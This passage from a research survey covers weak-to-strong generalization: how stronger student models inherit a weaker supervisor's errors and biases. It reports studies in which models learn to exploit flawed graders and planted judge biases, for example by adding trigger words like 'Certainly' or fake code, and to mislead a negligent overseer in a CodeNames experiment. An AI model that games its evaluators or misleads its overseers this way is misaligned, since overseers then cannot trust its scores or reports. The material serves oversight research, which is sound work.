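For Student A, this gives 0.5 + (0.90 − 0.86) ÷ 0.4 = 0.6. By the same formula, a student repeats more than half of its supervisor's mistakes exactly when it agrees with the supervisor more often than with the truth.

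Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with their supervisors, both overall and separately for items the supervisor got right and wrong. Ordinary students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors were right. A student that was always right would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right, so higher agreement means the student repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

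When a question has several wrong options, two models can both be wrong but give different answers, and error agreement counts only identical answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a more refined measure of similarity that distinguishes different mistakes and accounts for the models' probabilities. The paper finds that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities increase. A student may therefore share some of a real supervisor's mistakes before seeing any of the supervisor's labels. The ceiling model's error agreement gives a baseline for this overlap.

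### Anthropic's testbed

In 2025, Anthropic proposed a version of the experiment for students that produce outputs and receive a reward. It has four steps, in which R* is again the true reward and R the flawed one:

1. Insert systematic errors into R* to get R.
2. Make sure the student understands the errors, for example by explaining some of them in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation.
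3. Train the student on R, with or without a technique meant to limit the damage.
4. Score the student on R*.

The proposal includes explaining the errors because its target is a student capable enough to predict where R is too high, and today's models might not notice a planted error that a more capable model would spot at once. If a student trains on R and still does well on R*, it may have learned the intended task despite knowing how to cheat, which would be good news. Or it may never have found the error, in which case the result isn't evidence about how a student that did find it would behave.

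EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding tasks with flawed graders that a model can exploit. Qwen models learned to exploit the graders very slowly unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of exploits, they got much better at exploits they had not seen before, but only when asked to use them. GPT-OSS models improved whether asked or not. An experiment on Qwen models without such an instruction might have made the graders seem safer than they were.

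Being able to produce the rewarded behaviour isn't enough either. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in an AI judge and found that the student exploited them in six of eight settings. In one of the other two, the bias was a bonus for blessing phrases, which the student produced 99% of the time when asked for them directly. The researchers suspect that the phrases were so rare in its ordinary answers to that kind of task that training had little chance to reward them.

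A more direct check is whether the student can predict the evaluator's decisions. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model can tell what a flawed evaluator will accept. In its coding environment, visible exploitation appeared only after the model had measurably developed this ability.

The simplest way to make sure the student understands the errors is to explain them in the training prompt, but this can change what the student learns. Wichers and colleagues added instructions to their training prompts that asked for the unwanted behaviour, such as code that works only on the given test case. When they removed the instructions at test time, the students showed less of the behaviour than students trained without the instructions. A student that learns about the error rule from a training prompt may therefore do well on R* only because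 the prompt is gone. Experimenters can check this by scoring the student with and without the prompt.

### Studies that have carried out the design

Egashira and colleagues come closest to a direct implementation, although they did not explain the errors to their students. The students added and subtracted strings of decimal numbers. The researchers put one kind of error at a time into a faultless checker, trained the students on the checker's reward, and measured the true reward throughout. They also ran controls with random errors.

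| Checker's error | Effect on true performance |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, usually with a similar final result |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, with a similar final result |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Stalls at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a faultless checker |
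| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

Gupta and Joshi give the percentages and note one exception to the first row, a student that ended lower when the checker randomly rejected half of all correct answers.

The two trigger words had such different effects because of the habits that came with them. Students rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then did mostly sound arithmetic. Students rewarded for "python" wrote what looked like computer code and then a made-up result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage. They use the true reward to score each output against the other attempts at the same question, then average the scores of the outputs that contain the trigger. Training collapsed when a trigger was common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage, and usually stalled when a common trigger had a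 positive one. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to die out without doing harm.

They also showed that a checker with fewer errors can be worse. When they halved the range of accepted near misses, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer, the initial error rate fell but the final results got worse. The one-sided range pushed the student to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

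Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to open-ended answers, which have no exact answer key. In their setup,

R = R* + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second AI judge detects the favoured feature and 0 otherwise. Tracking the two parts separately shows when a student stops improving and starts collecting the bonus. A model trained on health questions scored 47.4 on a health benchmark without a planted bias and 36.1 with a bonus for praising itself. R* here is itself the score of an AI judge, which may have biases of its own, so "true" means only "without the planted bias".

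In the addition experiment by Harris and colleagues, each training prompt explains the errors by stating how suggestible the evaluator is. At test time, the prompt describes an evaluator that is not suggestible at all, a level the student never saw in training. Training with these descriptions lowered false approvals of wrong answers from 47.9% to 21.6% and raised accuracy from 51.5% to 73.8%, compared with training without them. Randomly shuffled descriptions gave no improvement, so the benefit came from the descriptions' content, not the extra text.

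This experiment provides better evidence on whether knowledge of the evaluator can help than on whether students learn error rules, because the model already had a false approval rate of 47.4% before any training. Training on the flawed reward failed to remove this existing habit of agreeing.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a coding version, aimed at the wider misbehaviour that can follow from learning to cheat. Its 103 problems have deliberately incorrect tests, and the system prompt hints at ways to pass them, such as ending the program before any test runs. The control is the same environment with the loopholes closed.

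Another option is to reward the student for finding the errors. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes experiments with a simplified version of the word game CodeNames. A model gives a clue, a fixed program guesses words, and the model scores a point for each good word guessed before the first bad one. A negligent overseer checks the clue against only two of the four bad words. Some students also receive an extra reward for clues that the overseer rates higher than a faultless overseer would.

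| Overseer in training | Extra reward for misleading it | Overseer's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | No | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Negligent | No | 4.22 | 2.78 |
| Negligent | Yes | 4.00 | 1.73 |

The extra reward lowered the true score by more than a third, while the overseer detected only a small decline. Ordinary training had exploited only part of the overseer's weakness. The result gives an idea of how badly oversight could fail, but not of how likely such a failure is, because few developers would reward a model for misleading them.

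In nearly all these studies, the researchers planted the errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead uses a set of programming tests that developers already train on, and identifies the wrong solutions that the tests accept for each task before training begins. This is more realistic, but experimenters who find errors rather than choose them have less control over what else differs between the affected tasks and the rest.

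### Other explanations for the result

Even with a random control, several things can look like a learned error rule or hide one.

Corrupting labels can change the class balance. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are correct, but only 40 of the 200 long ones are. Inverting the labels on the long answers changes 160 from "incorrect" to "correct" and 40 from "correct" to "incorrect", so the share of "correct" labels rises from 50% to 62%. A student might then accept more answers of every length without having learned anything about length. The experimenter can flip equal numbers of labels from each class, or use the same 160 and 40 flips in the random control. Testing on short answers also helps, because a general tendency to accept would show up there. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets before creating weak labels by dropping items from any class that made up more than 55%.

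Another risk is using the true labels to decide when to stop training. Students often improve at first and then get worse as they fit the supervisor's errors, so stopping at the best moment hides the damage. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, stopping this way gave a PGR about 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and about 10 points higher than stopping according to the supervisor's labels. Someone who had only a weak supervisor would not have the true labels. The remedy is to stop according to the supervisor's labels on held-out items, or at a point fixed in advance, and to report the whole training curve. Tuning a method's settings against the true labels carries the same risk. Burns and colleagues checked results against the true labels many times during development, but they left their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of those checks.

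A student can show a preference for the error rule over the truth only if it could already answer correctly. The ceiling model, which is trained on true labels, should therefore be accurate on the items the rule covers, not just on average. But that training may have taught it to answer items the student could not answer beforehand. Testing the student before fine-tuning, with a few worked examples in its prompt, helps to check for this.

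Finally, the rule may be too complicated to learn from the available data. Low error agreement is then little evidence of what the student would do with an easier rule or more labels. One check is to train a copy of the student to predict which labels are wrong. If the rule inverts labels, the copy should also be trained to reproduce the wrong labels, since spotting a long answer is easier than judging it and reversing the judgment. In an extreme case, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt so that copying it was trivial. It is also worth repeating the experiment with more data and larger students, which may learn a rule that the first student could not.

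All of these experiments need to be run several times. In Harris and colleagues' experiment, the model never stopped agreeing in three of the nine runs with truthful descriptions, and Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed. Either experiment could have supported the opposite conclusion if it had been run only once.

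## What did OpenAI's tests with constructed errors find?

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues published three experiments in which they controlled either the pattern of the supervisor's errors or how easily a student could copy them. Students became much more accurate than the labels they were trained on when they could not predict the mistakes, but barely more accurate when the supervisor was trivial to copy.

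The three experiments are in an appendix to a larger study, and that study's ordinary results are the baseline. The study used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Small models supervised large ones on three kinds of task.

| Task | What the student predicts | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
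| 22 language datasets | Yes or no | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | The best move | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 0.4 when the two models are close in size |
| ChatGPT preference data | Which of two replies people preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Other groups have since repeated the ordinary experiment on newer models. None of the repeats described below includes the tests with constructed errors, so the results of those tests still come from models that are now three years old.

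### A supervisor the student can copy exactly

One test used SciQ, a collection of science questions. Burns and colleagues ran each item through a mid-sized model and saved its features, the numbers the model uses to represent the item internally. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that weigh the features and answer yes or no, without changing the model. The supervisor's probe received only the first k features, while the student's received those and more, so the student's probe could copy the supervisor's exactly by giving the extra ones zero weight.

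Each supervisor learned from 10,000 true labels and then labelled another 13,000 items for the student. The researchers also made two other kinds of label for comparison.

| Labels the student learned from | Result |
|---|---|
| Those of a supervisor with fewer features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| True labels with random flips, at the same accuracy | Accuracy well above that of the labels |
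| Those of a supervisor with 300 features, plus random flips | Accuracy close to that of the 300-feature supervisor before the flips |

Students whose supervisors made copyable errors agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. These students were hardly more accurate than their supervisors, so they must have repeated more than half of the mistakes. They still disagreed with their supervisors on some items, probably because, as Burns and colleagues suggest, the data were limited and the training lightly penalized large weights.

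The theory of linear students predicts this poor result because, in the terms of *Accuracy Is Not Value*, the student can represent all of the supervisor's error. But a student that can copy its supervisor's errors does not always do so, as Wu and Sahai showed with a linear student.

In the mixed condition, the student removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones. Its PGR could still look good. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is right on 75% of items, and random flips lower the accuracy of its labels to 65%. If the strong ceiling is 85% and the student gets back to 75%, its PGR, measured from the accuracy of the labels it saw, is (75 − 65) ÷ (85 − 65) = 0.5, although it may have corrected none of the supervisor's systematic errors. A real supervisor's labels may well mix both kinds of error, so a positive PGR does not show that a student has corrected systematic ones.

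### Six label sets with the same error rate

Burns and colleagues also fine-tuned whole models on label sets with errors on different examples. For each language dataset, they used a real weak model's labels and built five other sets with the same error rate by flipping true labels.

| Label set | Which labels are wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Real supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong | Systematic, from lack of ability |
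| Random | Any | Random |
| Longest prompts | Those on the items with the most characters | Systematic and easy to detect |
| Shortest prompts | Those on the items with the fewest characters | Systematic and easy to detect |
| Strong model unsure | Those on the items where the ceiling model is least confident | Systematic, on items that are hard for the student |
| Strong model sure and right | Those on the items the ceiling model gets right most confidently | Adversarially correlated |

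PGR and the benefit of the confidence loss both varied widely from set to set. The confidence loss is an added training term that rewards the student for keeping its confident predictions when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. The results are charted separately for each dataset and not averaged, so they show that the location of errors matters but do not rank the six sets overall.

The type of error also affected the course of training. On three datasets, the researchers tracked how often the student agreed with its labels during training. With a real supervisor, students often generalised well at first and then began to learn the supervisor's errors. They learned the errors much faster when these fell on the longest prompts. With random errors, students often kept improving to the end, because they learned the signal in the labels but not the errors. This fits the earlier Bayesian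 calculation, which favoured error rules with a short description.

The comparison with the real supervisor is imperfect because the real model's labels were probabilities. An uncertain label might be 0.55, whereas flipping a true label turns a certain yes into a certain no. Students trained on the real supervisor's labels therefore had some information about which labels were less reliable, which students trained on the constructed sets lacked.

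Burns and colleagues list adversarial bias among the error structures they wanted to cover, and the errors on confidently correct items fit that description best. In the running example, the supervisor is wrong on 200 of 1,000 items and the ceiling model on 50. If a student performed like the ceiling model except that it repeated all 200 wrong labels, it would be no more accurate than the supervisor.

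- If the wrong labels are on the items the ceiling model is least sure of, its own 50 failures may all be among them. The student is then wrong on 200 items, and its PGR is 0.
- If they are on the items the ceiling model is surest of, the student is wrong on those 200 and on the other 50 as well. Its accuracy falls to 75%, below the supervisor's 80%, and its PGR is −0.33.

Errors on items the student finds obvious do the most harm if the student copies them. They may also be the hardest to copy, because the student has the strongest grounds for rejecting a wrong label on these items and little reason to reject one on an item it cannot judge. None of the six sets rewards outputs that the student can learn to produce.

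A supervisor that judges easy items well and hard items badly gives the student wrong labels on hard items and also leaves it without reliable examples of them. Burns and colleagues studied this lack of examples separately by training models only on easy items with correct labels. In chess, they used puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated 2000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without any puzzle training, or slightly worse.

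The language datasets gave a similar result. Accuracy generally rose as the researchers allowed harder items into the training set, even though the number of items stayed the same and all the labels were correct. Some of students' shortfall under a real supervisor may therefore come from having too few good examples of hard items rather than from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

### The supervisor's opinion in the prompt

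Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's verdict into every prompt to make copying it as easy as possible. For example, if the supervisor had labelled an answer incorrect, the prompt ended with "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?"

| Training | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the opinion in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| With the confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

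Almost all of the improvement disappeared when the student could read the supervisor's verdict instead of having to work it out. The supervisor made the same mistakes on the same items as before, and the student had the same knowledge from pretraining, so this is the study's most direct evidence that ease of copying matters.

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but the uncertainty in its average effect is more than twice the average. A likely reason for its failure is that it strengthens whatever the student is already confident about. A student that has learned to repeat the stated opinion will be confident in the repeated answer, so the loss rewards copying too.

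The test resembles training an assistant to agree with its user. Someone states an opinion and asks for the assistant's view, and training rewards the answer that matches the opinion, whether or not it is correct. A student can earn the full reward just by repeating the opinion. The test is an extreme case because the prompt always includes an opinion and the label always matches it. People who rate an assistant's replies sometimes reward a correction, and they often don't state their opinions, so the assistant would have to guess them.

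The evidence has two gaps. A pretrained model may defer to a stated opinion even before weak-to-strong training, so some of the agreement might not be learned. Burns and colleagues also do not report what the trained students did when the opinion was missing. If the students went back to judging the answers themselves, the training would have taught them to use a convenient cue without weakening their understanding of the task. If they tried to guess the missing opinion, they would be much closer to the human simulator.

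### Larger students copied real errors less

The main study, which used real supervisors, found the opposite trend. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement and the larger students had more capacity to learn the mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this inverse scaling because the larger models did worse at what they were trained to do.

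Their explanation is that it is hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuned on limited data. They cite related findings from distillation, where a model learns to reproduce another's predictions and matching them is surprisingly difficult even with enough capacity.

On yes-or-no tasks, part of the trend is true by definition. A student that disagrees with a wrong label must give the right answer, so repeating fewer of the supervisor's mistakes means being more accurate where the supervisor is wrong. In chess, a position offers many possible moves, so a student can disagree with a wrong supervisor and still be wrong. Larger students agreed less with their supervisors there as well, but under the smallest supervisors their accuracy hardly rose with size. Some students of very weak supervisors copied them poorly and also did worse than the same model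 without any puzzle training.

Another result suggests that making students copy less is not enough. When the researchers added random noise to a real supervisor's labels, students became worse at predicting the supervisor's answers, especially early in training, but they did not end up more accurate.

Burns and colleagues ran an experiment with images to check that the results did not depend on answers the models had seen in pretraining. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were probes on DINO models, which had learned from unlabelled images. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of test images. The best student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42. So a student can improve on a real supervisor without having seen labelled answers in pretraining.

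### Students learned errors as training went on

Larger students still learned some of their supervisors' errors. On the ChatGPT preference data, students close in size to their supervisors usually improved throughout training. When the size gap was large, accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall well before the student had gone through the data once. The student was probably learning something general about how its supervisor went wrong, since it had not yet seen any example twice and so could not have memorised individual labels through repetition.

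Burns and colleagues estimated the damage by stopping each student when its accuracy on true labels peaked. Compared with training to the end, this raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the preference data and about 15 on the language datasets. The confidence loss reduced the damage. For language students far larger than their supervisors, choosing the stopping point with true labels rather than the supervisor's labels gained about 15 points with ordinary training but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

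Large students copied fewer errors overall but lost more accuracy during training. Both can happen because a large student can start out much better at the task, lose some of that advantage as it fits the supervisor's errors, and still finish with fewer of those errors than a small student.

The amount of data affects whether the decline appears. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a small artificial classification task in which a weak network supervised a stronger one.

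| Labels from the weak network | What happened to the strong network |
|---|---|
| 75 | Fitted its labels perfectly but stayed close to the weak network's accuracy on new items |
| 2,000 | Became more accurate than the weak network |
| 20,000 | Generalised early, then got worse with further training |

The decline with 20,000 labels looks like the one in OpenAI's models, and it fits the argument that a student with enough labels will eventually copy its supervisor. Collecting many more flawed labels could therefore do harm unless training stops in time.

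### What newer models have confirmed

Students still tend to outperform their supervisors. When EleutherAI used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise Llama 3 8B, the student improved on the supervisor on all 21 datasets that were hard enough to show a difference. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). This is consistent with OpenAI's result, since Burns and colleagues also found that the loss helped little when the student was not much larger than the supervisor.

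*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* repeats the experiment on a larger scale, with 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the original language tasks, and uses the confidence loss throughout. On average, the supervisors were right on 79.2% of items, the students on 82.5% and the ceiling models on 86.3%. Those averages give a PGR of about 0.46.

That study also looked at the items the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The students were right on 71.9% of these. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so on such tasks the students must have repeated the supervisor's error on the other 28.1%. Not all of these repeats show that a student learned an error rule, since even two students with the same training will not fail on exactly the same items. But the figure roughly indicates how often a student may repeat the supervisor's errors when it could have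 learned the right answer.

Students also gained less on tasks where their mistakes before training resembled their supervisor's (a correlation of −0.85). Much of this correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models, and it fell to −0.35 when the accuracy gap was held constant. The remaining correlation still suggests that shared mistakes limit what a student can correct, because the supervisor's labels repeat the student's own errors.

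Later work also found poor results on preference data. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe a test at Anthropic in which a Qwen model with half a billion parameters supervised one with four billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including plain training on the weak labels. Their best PGR on chat preferences was 0.23. AI agents later found methods that did far better on the same data.

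Evidence from tasks where the student writes out a solution is harder to interpret. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained large models on math answers written by smaller ones.

| Student and supervisor | PGR on school mathematics | PGR on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and 8B | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek 67B and 7B | 0.51 | 0.66 |

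They blame the low scores on overfitting to wrong answers. As evidence, they report that the lowest score rose from 0.07 to 0.99 when they kept only the questions on which the supervisor answered consistently. But their figures imply that the supervisor and the ceiling model were less than six points apart on that test, so each point of accuracy changes the PGR by about 0.18. A low PGR also shows only that the student gained little, not that it repeated the supervisor's particular wrong answers.

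### Why people may be easier to imitate than small models

The tests with real supervisors suggest that stronger students resist errors, while the test with the opinion in the prompt shows that this resistance can vanish. Both can be true if large models resisted the errors because they could not easily predict them. Pretraining on human writing probably makes people's errors easier to predict than a small model's.

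Burns and colleagues call this difference imitation saliency. They warn that it may make imitation a smaller problem in their setup than when humans supervise stronger models, which would inflate their results. If so, the trend with size could reverse under human supervision, because a larger model would be better at predicting the human rater. The same could happen with model supervisors if pretraining data come to include a lot of text from earlier models.

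The prompt test does not show how serious this would be, because it gave the student every verdict with perfect accuracy. A model that has learned about people from their writing could predict a particular rater's verdicts only some of the time. Such a model's results should fall somewhere between those on the original tasks and those with the opinion in the prompt, but the study does not show where. A more direct test would use human supervisors. Burns and colleagues proposed having schoolchildren supervise the strongest models, and in the 2024 conference version of their paper they suggested using people to label items outside their expertise.

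The three constructed tests are also limited to yes-or-no judgements. The larger study trained reward models, which score an assistant's replies, but did not then use those scores to train an assistant with reinforcement learning. During that training, an assistant could learn to give replies that the reward model overrates. Burns and colleagues list this as a question for later work.

The error rules are few and artificial. Apart from the random flips, each constructed label set reverses the correct labels for some group of items. None uses labels from a simpler test in place of the correct ones, such as accepting every long answer, which would be closer to a bias a person might have.

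## Do biases that supervisors really have pass to stronger students?

Real biases can pass from a supervisor to its student and do much more harm than random mistakes at the same error rate. The clearest evidence comes from image classifiers, where researchers can control how often a misleading feature appears in the training data. For language models, researchers have measured many biases in AI judges but have rarely tested whether a stronger student acquires them.

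### Cows on sand

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. For example, most photographs of cows show pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A classifier trained on them may rely on the background and misclassify a cow on sand. The photographs that break the pattern form the minority group.

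In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei study a supervisor that has learned from such data. Minority examples make up a share η_ℓ of the supervisor's training data and a share η_u of the unlabelled data that it labels for the student. In their theory, both models are linear and predict a number, and the student separates the animal from the background better than the supervisor does. If the two shares match, the student improves on its supervisor once it has enough labels. If they differ, the gain tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows, and the student can be worse than its supervisor even with unlimited labels.

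The formulas are simplest when the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways and the student has unlimited labels. Up to a common factor, their errors are then

supervisor's error = 1 + k + D(η_t − η_ℓ)²

student's error = 1 + D(η_u − η_ℓ)²

Here η_t is the minority share in the test, k is the number of dimensions the supervisor uses to represent the background, and D measures how far apart typical and untypical photographs lie in its representation. The last term of the student's error equals the extra error in the supervisor's labels on the student's own photographs, so that extra error passes to the student in full.

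For a balanced test (η_t = 0.5), with k = 1 and D = 20, the formulas give:

| Minority share for the supervisor | Minority share for the student | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 | −0.6 |

If the supervisor learned from a skewed mix of photographs, the student does worse when trained on a balanced mix than on the same skewed one. The supervisor labels typical photographs well and unusual ones badly, so a balanced mix contains many more bad labels. A student trained on the skewed mix gets mostly good labels, and because it can tell the animal from the background, what it learns carries over to unusual photographs, such as those of cows on sand.

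The student's error in these formulas does not depend on η_t, so it is the same for both groups. A student can therefore be equally accurate on typical and untypical photographs and still have inherited substantial error from a biased supervisor. When the student represents backgrounds more as its supervisor does, the gain is smaller and its errors can differ between the groups.

The theory covers a mild form of bias. With unlimited correct labels, its supervisor would learn to classify correctly even from skewed photographs. The supervisor's labels are less reliable on the minority group because it was trained on few examples from that group. This is more like the errors that depend on difficulty than like a fixed rule that grass means cow.

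### The same effect in real images

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the prediction on four image collections, using ten supervisor–student pairs drawn from five pretrained models. They left the pretrained features unchanged and trained only a final layer. Some of these collections contain very few examples of certain groups. The original Waterbirds training set, for example, has 3,498 landbirds on land but only 56 waterbirds on land, and BFFHQ, a collection of faces, has 9,552 young women but only 48 young men.

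| Dataset | What is correlated | Original minority share | Balanced supervisor: gain rose with η_u | Skewed supervisor: gain fell as η_u rose to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | 5% | 10 of 10 pairs | 7 of 10 pairs |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog and indoor or outdoor scene | 5% | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

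The supervisor stays the same within each comparison, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. The counts are for average accuracy. On the group where the student did worst, more balanced data reduced the gain under a skewed supervisor in 22 of 30 cases. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

So collecting more varied examples for the student does not fix a supervisor that never learned to judge them, and it often lowers accuracy, though it did not in 8 of the 40 pairs. When the student's images were as skewed as the supervisor's, students still beat their supervisors on average on all four datasets. Liu, Dong and Lei propose retraining the student on its most confident items, which works partly by removing minority items again.

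### Real errors against random ones in medical images

These experiments vary the supervisor's bias but don't compare it with random errors. Xu, James and Ryu (2026) made that comparison with medical images in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. Their supervisor is BiomedCLIP, a model trained to match biomedical images with text, which can label an image by choosing the description that fits best. Students trained on its labels and a small number of expert labels. For the control, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate.

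They scored the students by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With 100 expert labels, the results were:

| Dataset | Error rate | AUC with BiomedCLIP's errors | AUC with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAM: does a patch of lymph-node tissue contain cancer? | 27.2% | 0.847 | 0.958 |
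| ISIC 2019: which of eight skin lesions is it? | 20.5% | 0.605 | 0.798 |
| NIH-CXR: which of 15 labels apply to a chest X-ray? | 28.3% | 0.619 | 0.575 |

On PCAM, the real errors lowered students' AUC by 0.09 to 0.11, depending on the number of expert labels. Students recovered well from random errors but stayed near BiomedCLIP's AUC of 0.84 when they learned from its real ones. They were capable of the task, since a student trained only on 5,000 expert labels reached 0.970. Adding BiomedCLIP's labels to those 5,000 lowered the student's AUC towards the supervisor's, to 0.954 with 1,000 added labels, 0.937 with 5,000 and 0.874 with 50,000.

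Larger students did not avoid the supervisor's bias either. Xu and colleagues tested six networks with 8 million to 89 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). With at most 50 expert labels, each network's best AUC was between 0.841 and 0.865.

All these students are much smaller than BiomedCLIP, which has 400 million parameters, so the experiment is not weak-to-strong in the usual sense. It does resemble weak-to-strong training in that the students could do far better than their supervisor if trained on correct labels. But they had learned mostly from everyday photographs, so they had little prior knowledge of tumours to counteract the supervisor's mistakes. A language model that already understands its task might be less affected by such mistakes.

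### Why the X-ray result went the other way

On the chest X-rays, real errors did less harm than random ones, by 0.027 to 0.044 AUC. Xu and colleagues begin their explanation with the rarity of most findings, since individual diseases appear in only 0.2% to 17.7% of the images. Suppose a disease appears in 100 of 5,000 X-rays, or 2%. Randomly flipping 28.3% of the labels leaves about 72 of those 100 labeled positive, but it also labels about 1,390 of the other 4,900 positive, so only about one positive label in twenty is correct.

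BiomedCLIP's errors leave more of the information intact. The researchers had it score each X-ray only as normal or abnormal and used that score for all 15 labels. The score can't distinguish one disease from another, but a patient with any of them is more likely to have an abnormal X-ray. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, students reached an AUC of 0.752 with BiomedCLIP's labels and 0.534 with randomly flipped ones.

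The same shortcut failed badly on one label. "No Finding", which applies to about 54% of the X-rays, marks patients with none of the listed diseases, so an abnormality score ranks the X-rays backwards. Students trained on 50 expert labels and 50,000 from BiomedCLIP had an AUC of 0.284 on this label, much worse than guessing. Yet their average AUC over all labels was 0.623, compared with 0.532 for students trained on the expert labels alone. The average can therefore improve even when a bias reverses the students' ranking on the most common label.

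The control also makes the real errors look better than a closer match would. BiomedCLIP's error rate on the normal-or-abnormal question is 28.3%, but the control flips each of the 15 labels at that rate. For rare diseases, this adds far more false positives than missed cases. A control that matched BiomedCLIP's balance of the two would be a fairer test of whether patterned errors do less harm than random ones.

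### When supervisor and student already share mistakes

In both sets of image experiments, the bias came from outside the student. A student may also share some of its supervisor's mistakes before training begins. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured this overlap in a repeat of OpenAI's experiment and found that such students gained less.

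Their measure, CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement), compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. CAPA adjusts for chance agreement because two very accurate models agree on most questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. A CAPA of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

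Two models that are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and always fully confident, would agree on 68% of them by chance (both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%). If they agree on 84%, CAPA is (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 12% of the questions, so each repeats 60% of the other's mistakes, compared with 20% by chance.

Goel and colleagues found the link between overlap and gain using supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion, but it is only a correlation. Showing that shared mistakes cause the smaller gain would require making one model's mistakes less similar to the other's without changing its abilities, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

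The results also suggest that students can distinguish their supervisor's right labels from its wrong ones to some extent. On questions where only the supervisor or only the ceiling model was right, students repeated the supervisor's wrong answers 28.1% of the time and followed its right answers 42.2% of the time. A student that ignored its supervisor would avoid the errors but also lose the corrections. A student that correctly answered every question that either model got right would have an accuracy of 89.2%, about three points above the strong ceiling.

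Using several supervisors doesn't necessarily reveal a shared bias. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves, for linear students, that disagreements among supervisors reveal only the errors they don't share. If every supervisor favours long answers to the same degree, their labels will agree and the preference will look like the truth.

Language models that judge other models' answers have a related bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without giving the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 67%, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on a multiple-choice version of the test.

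### Length, position and style in AI judges

Developers often use language models to compare two answers and then train another model on the verdicts. Researchers can measure these judges' biases without any new training. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of such judges, showed them each pair in both orders. When judging overall quality, they picked the answer shown first both times for 16.4% of pairs, and the answer shown second both times for 5.4%. When people considered two answers equally good but a judge chose one, it chose the longer one 68.7% of the time.

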